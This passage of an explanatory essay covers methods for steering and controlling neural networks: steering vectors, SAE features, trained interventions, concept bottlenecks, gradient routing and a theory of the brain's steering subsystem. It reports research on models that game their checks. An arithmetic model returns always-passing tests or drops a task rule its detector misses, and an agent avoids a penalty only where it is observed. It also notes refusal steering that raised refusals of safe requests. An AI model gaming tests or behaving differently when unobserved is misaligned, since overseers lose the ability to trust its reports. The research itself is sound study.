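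The demonstration showed that one feature out of millions can dominate a commercial model's answers. But the intervention would fail almost any specification for a control signal, because the model mentioned the bridge in most replies, whether or not it was relevant. The company called the change "precise" and "surgical", which fairly describes the edit but not the resulting behaviour.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a more careful test on the same model. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, using factors from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are also multiples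 of the maximum value, the published setting for the bridge feature was twice the upper limit of 5.

Within the usable range, several features had large effects in the expected direction. Raising the factor for a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Setting the factor for a multiple-perspectives feature to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions.

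Other results did not match the labels. The feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. The smallest of these figures may be noise, because the researchers sampled just ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, so some side effects may come from a distorted reading of the question. But a label based on activating text describes only what a feature is about, not which way it will shift the model's answers or what else it will affect.

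Side effects also appeared in a much smaller model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

### Features that detect and features that act

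A feature can fire on a concept but fail to produce it when amplified. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose that this happens because many features mainly represent the model's input, while others mainly promote its next output. They studied randomly chosen features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which Google has released openly.

One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing about primary things. The later layers used the feature as a record of the input and predicted what usually follows. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 did not fire on the word "hair", but at a suitable dose it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. At too high a dose, the model wrote "hair" over and over.

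To tell such features apart without steering hundreds of texts, Arad and colleagues compute two scores.

1. Multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions. The 20 tokens with the highest results are the feature's expected output.
2. For the input score, find the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, and calculate the share of them that are among these 20.
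3. For the output score, run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") with the feature strongly amplified. Take the most highly ranked of the 20 tokens and multiply its probability by a number that is near 1 if the token ranks near the top of the vocabulary and near 0 if it ranks near the bottom. Strictly, the score is the increase in this product over the unsteered model, but on a neutral prompt the unsteered value is negligible.

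The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

Discarding features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of expected tokens in a steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, this test is close to circular because it selects features that promote certain tokens and then counts those tokens.

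A better test is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Filtering raised the average score there from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (21%), on a scale up to 2. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the filtered scores with the benchmark's original, lower results for SAEs. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature removes its concept from the average. The higher average is therefore partly due to the remaining concepts being easier, and a developer who needs a discarded concept still has no signal for it.

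The output score also suits concepts with characteristic words, such as hair, better than concepts without them, such as sycophancy. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic after a false claim but correct after a true one, so a feature that controlled sycophancy perfectly could well have a low output score.

Poor labels may be as much of a problem as poor features. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They kept the best-matching pairs of features and tags. Features chosen this way steered much better than features with their standard, machine-written labels. The procedure also required a minimum output score, but removing that requirement made the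 results only modestly worse. So a well-chosen label based on the text that activates a feature can predict the feature's effect, at least for topics such as baseball.

A concept may also need more than one feature. In a larger dictionary, a feature for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones, and using only the best of them leaves out part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was consistently suboptimal. Features whose directions were similarly close to a trained probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, which is a reason to include a feature's neighbours.

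### Training the intervention for its effect

A developer who cares mainly about the effect on the output can also optimise for it directly. *ReFT* (Wu et al., 2024), short for representation finetuning, freezes all the weights and trains a small function that edits the model's activations. The training examples are prompts with the desired answers. Each training step adjusts the function slightly to make those answers more probable, just as ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights.

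Their main version edits $r$ directions at once. With $r = 1$, the rank-1 form, it is

$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b - u \cdot h)\,u,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1. Training sets $u$, the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The developer chooses the layers and the token positions, usually a few at the start and end of the prompt.

The formula is the one for fixing a component at a value $c$, except that $c$ is now $w \cdot h + b$, which depends on the activation $h$. With $u$ = (0.8, 0.6), $w$ = (0.5, 0) and $b$ = 4, the activation (1, 2) has a component of 2 along $u$ and a learned target of 4.5, so the edit adds 2.5 units. The activation (6, 2) has a component of 6 and a target of 7, so the edit adds only 1. The developer chooses the training examples and where to apply the edit, and training determines the direction and size of the edit.

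Such interventions can be very small. On LLaMA-7B, a set with 0.031% as many trained parameters as the model has weights averaged 80.2% accuracy on eight tests of common sense. LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, averaged 74.7% with 0.826%. LoRA did better on arithmetic problems, which the model had to work through in writing, scoring 46.9% against 42.6% for the interventions. Wu and colleagues suggest that interventions on the prompt's representations have less influence as the answer gets longer.

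A plain steering vector can also be trained, and this intervention is even smaller. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) develops a method for training vectors that act only on the prompt. A vector of length $n$ and its coefficient have $n + 1$ learned numbers, while rank-1 representation finetuning has $2n + 1$. Representation finetuning also often needs a rank of 4 or more to work well. The 2025 work on vectors optimised on a single example reduces the amount of training data instead. A developer can write one example of a suspected behaviour and train a vector to produce it.

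### What the optimisation gives up

Optimising an intervention for its effect strengthens control. In the AxBench results that Arad and colleagues reproduce, a rank-1 trained intervention scored 0.630, while the difference in means scored 0.322 at the same layer. But optimising for the effect also weakens the claim that the developer has found a concept the network already had.

Suppose the second coordinate of a two-dimensional activation is 0 on all ordinary text, and the next layer computes a tendency to disagree as the first coordinate plus 10 times the second. Contrast pairs of ordinary text differ only in the first coordinate, so they give the direction (1, 0). Training a vector of length 1 for the largest effect gives roughly (0.1, 0.995), which is about ten times as strong. The trained vector works mainly by changing the second coordinate, which carries no information about disagreement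 in ordinary text, so it moves the activation to values that ordinary text never produces. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may likewise create new causal pathways in the model or change the strength of existing ones.

Representation finetuning developed from interchange interventions, which partly protect against this. An interchange intervention replaces the current activation's component along $u$ with the component from the model's activation on a second, real input. If the output changes as though only the concept had changed, that is evidence that $u$ carries the concept. In the example, swapping the second coordinate does nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs. But a direction that mixes the two coordinates can still pass this test. Representation finetuning removes the protection entirely because it uses a learned value instead of one from a second input.

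A developer who cares only about the target behaviour may accept this. However, a direction is useless as a trigger if ordinary text never varies along it, because its reading is the same on every input. This may partly explain why the fine-tuned directions in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* were better at steering than at detection.

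## Building the control points in during training

Steering vectors, SAE features and trained interventions are all fitted to a finished network. A developer can instead choose where the control signal will act before training, so that the network learns its task with the control point in place. The developer then doesn't have to search for a control point or rely on a learned dictionary to contain the right concept. After retraining, the control point is still in the same place, whereas a steering vector has to be found again.

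Choosing where to put a control point doesn't determine what the network learns there. If it did, this case would be close to decisive. The designs below differ mainly in how they try to control what the network learns at the chosen place.

### Dials, modules and a boss controller

Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which Perez et al. (2018) used to answer questions about images, gives each feature $x_c$ in a network its own scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$:

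$$x_c' = \gamma_c x_c + \beta_c.$$

Suppose two features have the values 2 and 5. Scales of 3 and 0, with shifts of 0 and 1, turn them into 6 and 1, so the signal triples the first feature and replaces the second with a constant. Adding a steering vector is the special case in which every scale is 1. In FiLM, a second network takes the question as input and outputs the scales and shifts. The designer gives every feature a scale and a shift, but the network learns what each feature represents during training, so anyone setting them by hand would face the addressing problem again.

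Andreas et al. (2016) used whole modules as control points instead of adjustable values. Their method, neural module networks, assembles a new network from modules for each question. For "What colour is the tie?", one module locates the tie and passes the result to another, which names a colour. Replacing the first module with one that locates hats should make the network name the hat's colour. However, training on final answers alone does not stop the first module from passing on the colour along with the location.

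*MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the boundaries between modules on the robot's physical parts. An engineer lists which joints form a leg and which form a body segment, and all the legs share one module. A "boss" network receives observations of the whole robot and sends each module a vector, which the module combines with readings from its own joints to produce motor commands.

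The boss could defeat this design by sending the finished motor commands and leaving the modules with nothing to do. To prevent that, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues first train an ordinary controller $F$, then train the boss $B$ and the module $W$ to imitate it while adding random noise $\eta$ to the boss's signal. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(W(B(s) + \eta) - F(s)\right)^2$$

over the robot's states $s$ and the noise. Take an arm with five motors that pushes a lever. A module that simply passes on five commands also passes on the noise in all five. A module that responds mainly to the desired angle, and works out the five commands itself, ignores most of the noise. The second kind is also easier to reuse, because the boss for a new robot only has to learn which angle to ask for. When the researchers moved modules from a six-legged robot to one with twelve legs, and in their other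 transfer tests, training was at least as efficient as with two existing methods.

The engineer chose where the signals act, but training the boss determined what they mean, so anyone who wanted to command a leg directly would first have to find out what its module does with each signal.

### Overwriting a named concept

Concept bottleneck models fix what each control point means as well as where it is. Koh et al. (2020) used them to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify birds. The first part of the model maps an image to concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as bone spurs. The second part computes the answer from those concepts alone, so a person who disagrees with a concept's value can overwrite it and have the answer recomputed.

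Suppose the second part computes severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (joint narrowing). For one X-ray, the model gives spurs a value of 0.9 and narrowing a value of 0.2, so the severity is 2.05. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a shadow and sets the spur value to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.7. The address is a single named number, and the dose is the value the radiologist types in.

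The main objection is that concept values can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Mahinpei et al. (2021) demonstrated this problem, called leakage. For example, severity might also depend on an old fracture, which is not on the list of concepts. Training both parts together for accuracy could then produce a spur value of 0.90 for patients with spurs and no fracture, and 0.99 for patients with both. The second part could learn to add a point when the value is above 0.95. If a radiologist then confirms the spurs in a patient with no fracture and changes 0.90 to 1, the predicted severity rises by a point, even though the radiologist only agreed with the model.

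Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the extra digits. Another remedy is to train the second part on the human labels instead of the first part's outputs, so that it never learns to use those digits. Both remedies can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts omits information the task needs. Havasi et al. (2022) therefore proposed a side channel for the missing information, so that the named concepts no longer have to encode it. But the answer then depends partly on the side channel, so overwriting a concept may have less effect than the user expects.

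### Concept channels in language models

A few hundred named concepts cannot determine the next word of a text, so a language model with a strict concept bottleneck would perform poorly. Recent designs therefore feed in the concepts alongside the text, and the text acts as a very large side channel around the concepts.

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) describes CoCoMix, a method that trains a model to predict concepts as well as words. The concepts come from a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. A model with 1.38 billion parameters reportedly reached the same prediction accuracy on web text with 21.5% fewer training tokens than ordinary training. That figure doesn't include the work of extracting the concepts. The evidence for steering is more limited. It consists of sample texts in which raising a concept such as "month/year" or "aggressive tone" produced matching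 text.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) made control the main purpose of their model, MANCELLE-3B. An encoder reads a list of concepts, and a decoder writes the text using the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the text cannot alter the encoder's representation of the concepts.

They explain the benefit with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. To put numbers on their example, suppose a slang word has a 1% chance of coming next in a Wikipedia text and a 10% chance on Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far. If it assigns a 90% probability to Wikipedia, it gives the slang word a probability of 1.9%. A few chatty sentences could shift the 90% to Reddit, which would raise the slang word's probability to 9.1%. A model that receives "Wikipedia" as a separate input doesn't have to infer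 the source, so the probability stays at 1%.

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on another model, Google's Gemma 3. Castillo and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of its 65,536 features as too rare, too common or too hard to interpret, then grouped and selected the rest to get 844 concepts. During pretraining, they ran the autoencoder on each segment of text and gave MANCELLE a sample of the segment's active concepts and a sample of its inactive ones. Because these labels describe text that the decoder has not yet written, they help it predict the next words, and it learns to depend on them. The researchers strengthened this dependence by splicing documents together, which made the earlier text less useful for prediction. When the finished model generates text, it predicts its own concepts for the next segment, and a person can blend in others.

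A feature that detects a concept may fail to produce it. MANCELLE addresses this by learning to write text in which the feature fires, so the same task trains both detection and steering. Descriptions of the concepts are still unreliable. Selecting concepts by matching their descriptions to a request gave a signal with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to one computed from examples. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

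On AxBench, MANCELLE-3B steered more strongly than four methods applied after training to Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size. Its steering also withstood text designed to undo it much better than ordinary prompting did. A 400-million-parameter MANCELLE steered far more strongly or fluently than a conventional model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, so the advantage does not come from the data alone. However, the separate channel does not protect against changes to the model's internals. Adding vectors to the residual stream weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as it weakened the methods applied after training.

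MANCELLE scored 35.0% on the MMLU knowledge test, against 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating the data nearly ten times, which they did because labelling text with the autoencoder takes a lot of compute. Labelling took 5–10% of the compute budget, and labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have needed about half as much compute as pretraining.

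### Gradient routing step by step

A developer may also want to isolate something the network will learn anyway, such as knowledge of virology, in a part that can be switched off. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change.

1. Label the training example, which can be a word, a document or an attempt at a task.
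2. Run the network on the example with the module switched on, and calculate the error.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient for each weight, meaning how a small change in the weight would change the error.
4. Multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the label. A mask of 1 lets the update through and a mask of 0 blocks it.
5. Update the weights and move on to the next example.

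In the simplest version, the update to a weight $\theta_k$ on an example $z$ is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \epsilon\, m_k(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $L$ is the error, $\epsilon$ the step size and $m_k(z)$ the mask.

Suppose a network predicts $(a + b)x$, where $a$ belongs to the main part and $b$ to a removable module. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, and a labelled example has input $x = 1$ and correct answer 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.55 and 0.45, so deleting the module still leaves a prediction of 0.55. If the mask blocks updates to $a$, training raises only $b$, to 0.8, and deleting the module leaves a prediction of 0.2, the same as the main part gave before training.

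Now suppose another example of the same kind arrives without its label. The network already predicts 1, so there is no error and $a$ does not change. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a module has learned something from labelled examples, it also handles similar unlabelled ones, so less error remains to train the rest of the network to do the same thing. If the developer had thrown away the labelled example, the unlabelled one would have taught $a$ to predict the answer on its own.

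Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and penalised large values to encourage specialisation. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half only. It could redraw the digits 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same blur every time. This check is demanding because it tests whether any information about 0–4 remains in the second half, not just whether the original decoder uses it.

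Researchers routed the learning from the word "California" in a 303-million-parameter language model to the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Steering the model towards California then required adding a single number to that coordinate. This is a very direct answer to the addressing problem, because the researchers had chosen the coordinate before training.

They also trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5 × 5 grid. They could see which one the agent reached in only some episodes, and used those episodes to train one module for reaching the diamond and another for reaching the ghost. They then steered the agent by relying on the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, this worked about as well as two other training methods did with six times as much observation. One of those methods penalised the agent when it was seen reaching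 the ghost, and the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and visit unobserved ones.

### Modules that form without labels

Gradient routing requires someone to decide which part of the network learns which function. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) encouraged modules to form without assigning functions to them, then worked out what each one did. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train small networks that steer an agent through a grid.

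Each neuron had a position on a plane, and the training penalty grew with each connection's size and length. Periodically, the researchers swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the important connections. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks separated into clusters.

Soligo and colleagues detected the modules by grouping neurons with an existing algorithm for finding communities in networks, then merging neighbouring groups as long as doing so improved two scores combined. One score measures isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. A module with internal weights totalling 9 and external weights totalling 1 has an isolation of 0.9. The other score measures how well the grouping matches a second grouping, based on which neurons are active together.

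Such a map shows that a module exists but not what it does. To find out, the researchers replaced all the values in a module with −50, which effectively disables it, and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In another task, disabling a module cut up and down moves by 95%. The modules had specialised by axis of movement, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

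At the point where modules appeared, the average reward had fallen by about 12% in two of the three environments and by 0.8% in the third. Training took 17% longer. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a grid task is unusually easy to divide along its axes.

### Whether a module holds all of its function and nothing else

The functions of a network's modules can be fully separated when people specify everything the modules do. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, describes networks in which each module carries out one step of a known algorithm. To find the smallest number in a list, one module copies the first number, another compares the current smallest with the next number, and a third stops the process. A controller switches on exactly one module at a time, and the others output zero. Each module does only its own step because Leon worked out its behaviour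 by hand instead of training it. This approach doesn't work for sycophancy or virology, because nobody can write down an algorithm for either.

A learned module can fail because some of the function remains elsewhere in the network or because the module also contains other things. To test for the first problem, a researcher deletes the module and measures what the network can still do. The comparison needs a fair baseline, because a network can learn a good deal about a topic from material on other topics.

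*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a removable module for each restricted topic. A model's score on a topic is the fraction of training a baseline model needed to predict text on that topic equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, deleting the module for stories about deadlines left the model with a score of 0.61 on them. The reasonable standard for comparison is a model that never trained on those stories, and one such model scored 0.65. Both models had learned most of what they needed from other stories. Deleting the module therefore removed about as much as deleting the data would have.

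A network may also keep knowledge that it no longer displays, so a second test measures how quickly further training brings the knowledge back. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to a small set of weights that they later set to zero. This model and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of a model trained on everything. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million.

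There is weaker evidence that a module contains only what was routed to it. After Cloud and colleagues routed "California" to one coordinate, that coordinate also lined up with the output directions for Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. This overlap, caused by absorption, helps if the aim is to remove everything related to a topic, but it is an unwanted side effect if a developer wants text about California and not Texas.

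Their virology experiment had a larger problem of the same kind. They routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the units raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the units clearly held much more than virology. The general ability was easier to restore. After the model was briefly fine-tuned on web text and then retrained on two of the biology texts, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology texts, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 words from the error calculation hardly changed the biology result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

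GRAM's separation was much cleaner. On the 44 story categories the researchers wanted to keep, it scored 0.94, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. In a separate experiment that varied the number of removable categories from 4 to 20, the score stayed around 0.88, so adding modules did little harm. Roland and colleagues also ran GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and report that it matched data filtering on both retention and removal.

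Modules that form without labels can also vary in how strongly they affect behaviour. In one of Soligo and colleagues' less strongly regularised networks, disabling the first module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the second reduced horizontal moves by only 42%.

Some functions may not be cleanly separable from others. A developer could build a sycophancy module by routing replies that agree with false claims to it. But agreeing with true claims probably uses much of the same computation, so deleting the module might reduce both kinds of agreement, as Buchan's steering vector did. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more favourable.

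### When the labels are wrong

If every label were correct, filtering out the unwanted data would be simpler than routing it for a developer who never needs that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on a 28-million-parameter model trained on stories, treating the fifth that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. With perfect labels, filtering was the most robust against retraining. With incomplete labels, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, but it also harmed performance on the other stories. A third method, which sent labelled and unlabelled stories through entirely separate modules, failed unless every label was present, because the module for unwanted stories was switched off on unlabelled ones and so could not learn from the unwanted stories among them.

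Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its training data had included 144 million unlabelled ones. About 0.7% of the unlabelled material had therefore leaked, whereas with filtering all of it would have. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

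The missing labels in that experiment were random, but a real detector tends to miss the same kind of case every time. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way the developer did not intend. Qwen3-8B, an openly released model, had to write an arithmetic expression that used each given number once to reach a target, and a program to test its answer. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, which the detector caught every time, or by removing the rule about using each number once, which the detector always missed.

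Penalising the attempts the monitor caught stopped the first kind of cheating, but the model learned to use the second kind in about 26% of its attempts. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and let the flagged attempts update only a removable set of added weights. Before they deleted these weights, the model cheated with fake tests in up to 38% of its attempts, but afterwards it hardly cheated. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. Deleting the added weights without first routing anything to them left cheating at about 22%, so the routing itself mattered.

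It is less clear that absorption explains this. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the weights set aside for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no comparably clear separation in exploratory tests on small models. A simpler explanation for the arithmetic task is that once a model earns full reward with fake tests, training puts little pressure on it to learn another way to cheat. This effect would not protect a developer whose training data already contain the undetected behaviour. Ward and colleagues found that routing worked in one such case, with a 32-billion-parameter model and labels on a random 20% of the cheating examples, but they trained only one model per method.

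Training on unlabelled good behaviour is also a problem, because it updates the removable weights as well as the permanent ones, so deleting the module can remove useful skills. Ward and colleagues counter this by training the model part of the time with the module switched off. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of six toy environments.

### The cost of retraining

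A steering vector takes minutes to compute on a finished model, but most of the methods in this section require pretraining. A developer who isolates the wrong function, or defines it too narrowly, must repeat the pretraining. MANCELLE's 844 concepts are partly meant to reduce this risk, since a developer can combine them into signals that nobody planned before training.

Routing adds little compute to training. Shilov and colleagues estimate that their method needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same performance on general knowledge. Routing can save a lot of compute when a developer needs several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues got five versions from one training run by switching modules on and off, where filtering would have needed five runs. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering. Anthropic, which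 collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

Ward and colleagues avoid pretraining by adding their removable weights to a finished model and routing only what it learns afterwards. This makes the method far easier to adopt, but it cannot isolate what the model had already learned. In the arithmetic task, the model cheated in 4.7% of its attempts before the routing began.

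## Hand-written controllers that read the network through learned predictors

To build a control point into a network, a developer has to decide before training where a concept should go. The developer could instead let training arrange the concepts freely, write only the controller by hand, and train small predictors to translate between the network and the controller. The most detailed version of this idea is a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He argues that animals already have such a controller, and that the genome is in the developer's position because it has to influence a network without information about that network's internal coordinates.

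### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems, according to whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It acquires a model of the world and generates plans. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome largely fixes what it does. It runs innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem supervisory signals, which correct its predictions, and control signals, which strengthen or suppress its current activity. On this view, humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts.

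The genome can easily connect one fixed circuit to another. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and the circuits for detecting the shape and for running are both innate. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second, mostly innate visual system in the brainstem.

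Innate detectors can't cover everything that matters to an animal, though. An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The steering subsystem produces at least part of that feeling but has no representation of "scientist" or "admiration".

### Thought assessors and the scorecard

Byrnes's solution is learned predictors he calls thought assessors. Each one takes in many signals from the learning subsystem and predicts a single quantity that the steering subsystem can measure or produce, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying. The steering subsystem later supplies the true value, and the assessor adjusts. The genome only has to specify which quantity each assessor predicts, not what the incoming signals mean.

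Suppose a child's "sweet taste" assessor receives two signals, one active when the child thinks of a biscuit tin and one active in the kitchen. It multiplies the signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ by weights that start at zero, and adds the results to get a prediction $p$. When the outcome $y$ arrives (1 for sweet, 0 for nothing), each weight changes in proportion to the error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + 0.5\,(y - p)\,x_i.$$

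| Event | Signals (tin, kitchen) | Prediction | Outcome | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats from the tin in the kitchen | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Enters the kitchen, eats nothing | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Eats from the tin in the kitchen | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Enters the kitchen, eats nothing | (0, 1) | 0.375 | 0 | (0.625, 0.19) |

With more repetitions, the weight on the tin approaches 1 and the weight on the kitchen approaches 0. The fixed circuitry contributed only the readings from the taste buds. If the child's brain had represented the tin with other neurons, the same procedure would have found those instead.

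The thought of a biscuit comes well before the taste. Byrnes handles the delay with a loop. As long as the steering subsystem has no better information, it returns the assessor's latest prediction as the correct answer. When the taste buds respond, it overrides this with the real value. So each prediction trains the one just before it. Suppose a child thinks of the tin, walks to the kitchen, opens the tin and eats, and each correction removes the whole error. After the first biscuit, the assessor predicts sweetness when the child opens the tin. After the second, it does so when the child walks to the kitchen, and after the third, when the child thinks of the tin. Temporal-difference learning, a method in reinforcement learning, is closely related.

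The assessors' outputs form what Byrnes calls a scorecard, with perhaps hundreds or thousands of entries. Each entry stands for the same quantity whatever the animal is thinking about, so fixed circuitry can use it. This circuitry combines the entries with its own information, such as hunger, to compute the thought's valence, an overall signal of how good or bad the thought is. A thought with high valence persists and can start a movement, while one with low valence is replaced by another thought.

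One of the assessors predicts valence itself, but Byrnes argues that the other entries are needed too. Suppose an animal has learned to expect an unpleasantly salty taste and then becomes short of salt. Its learned valence is still negative, but the entry for "about to taste salt" is high, and a fixed rule can treat that as good when the body lacks salt, without any relearning. This would make the design attractive to a developer, because changing the controller's rule would change the behaviour straight away.

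### What cell types can show

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer anatomical evidence for the two subsystems. Their review, which is not peer-reviewed, draws on atlases that classify neurons across the whole mouse brain by the genes they express. The atlases show the most cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex, where researchers had expected enormous variety because of its role in higher cognition. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations.

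Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, $T = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in a region and $T$ is the number of types. They report an exponent below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. For example, with an exponent of 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has 1.6 times as many types, but with an exponent of 1.2 it has 16 times as many. They argue that a general learning algorithm can grow by copying the same circuit, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinate them with breathing.

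This fits Byrnes's division, but it would also fit a brain without any thought assessors, because counting cell types doesn't show what the cells compute. A brainstem that controlled swallowing, breathing and temperature would need many specialised cells even if it sent the cortex no training signals. The boundary is also inexact, since the thalamus is one of the diverse regions but appears in neither of Chen and Macosko's lists of the subsystems' parts. The stimulation experiments they cite are more direct evidence for innate drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem produces thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

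There is less evidence for the assessors. The Asterisk essay cites fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, as you would expect if a brain trained many separate predictors. But the essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes himself presents it as his current belief, not as a consensus.

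### Sugar and human flourishing

An engineer could copy this design whether or not the brain uses it. The main objection is that fixed circuitry can only supply a true value for things it can recognise. A simple circuit can recognise that the animal is eating sugar, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises that people are flourishing, and without such a circuit an assessor for flourishing has no true values to learn from.

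When a critic raised this online, Byrnes replied that people could supply the true values. An AI system would watch many videos while people marked, second by second, the good examples of human flourishing and the moments when someone says that phrase. An assessor trained on these labels would probably come to depend most on the system's own concept of flourishing and related ones such as happiness and love. The developers would then reward the system's thoughts according to how strongly they activate that assessor. Byrnes called this "a lousy way" to do it, but said it had some chance of working after much more thought.

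The critic doubted that the assessor would generalise. As the system became more capable, it would generate plans unlike anything in the videos, and nobody could tell whether the assessor was judging them correctly. Byrnes shares this worry and fears that methods for reading a network's internals won't be good enough to check this.

I find a further asymmetry in the sugar case hard to get around.

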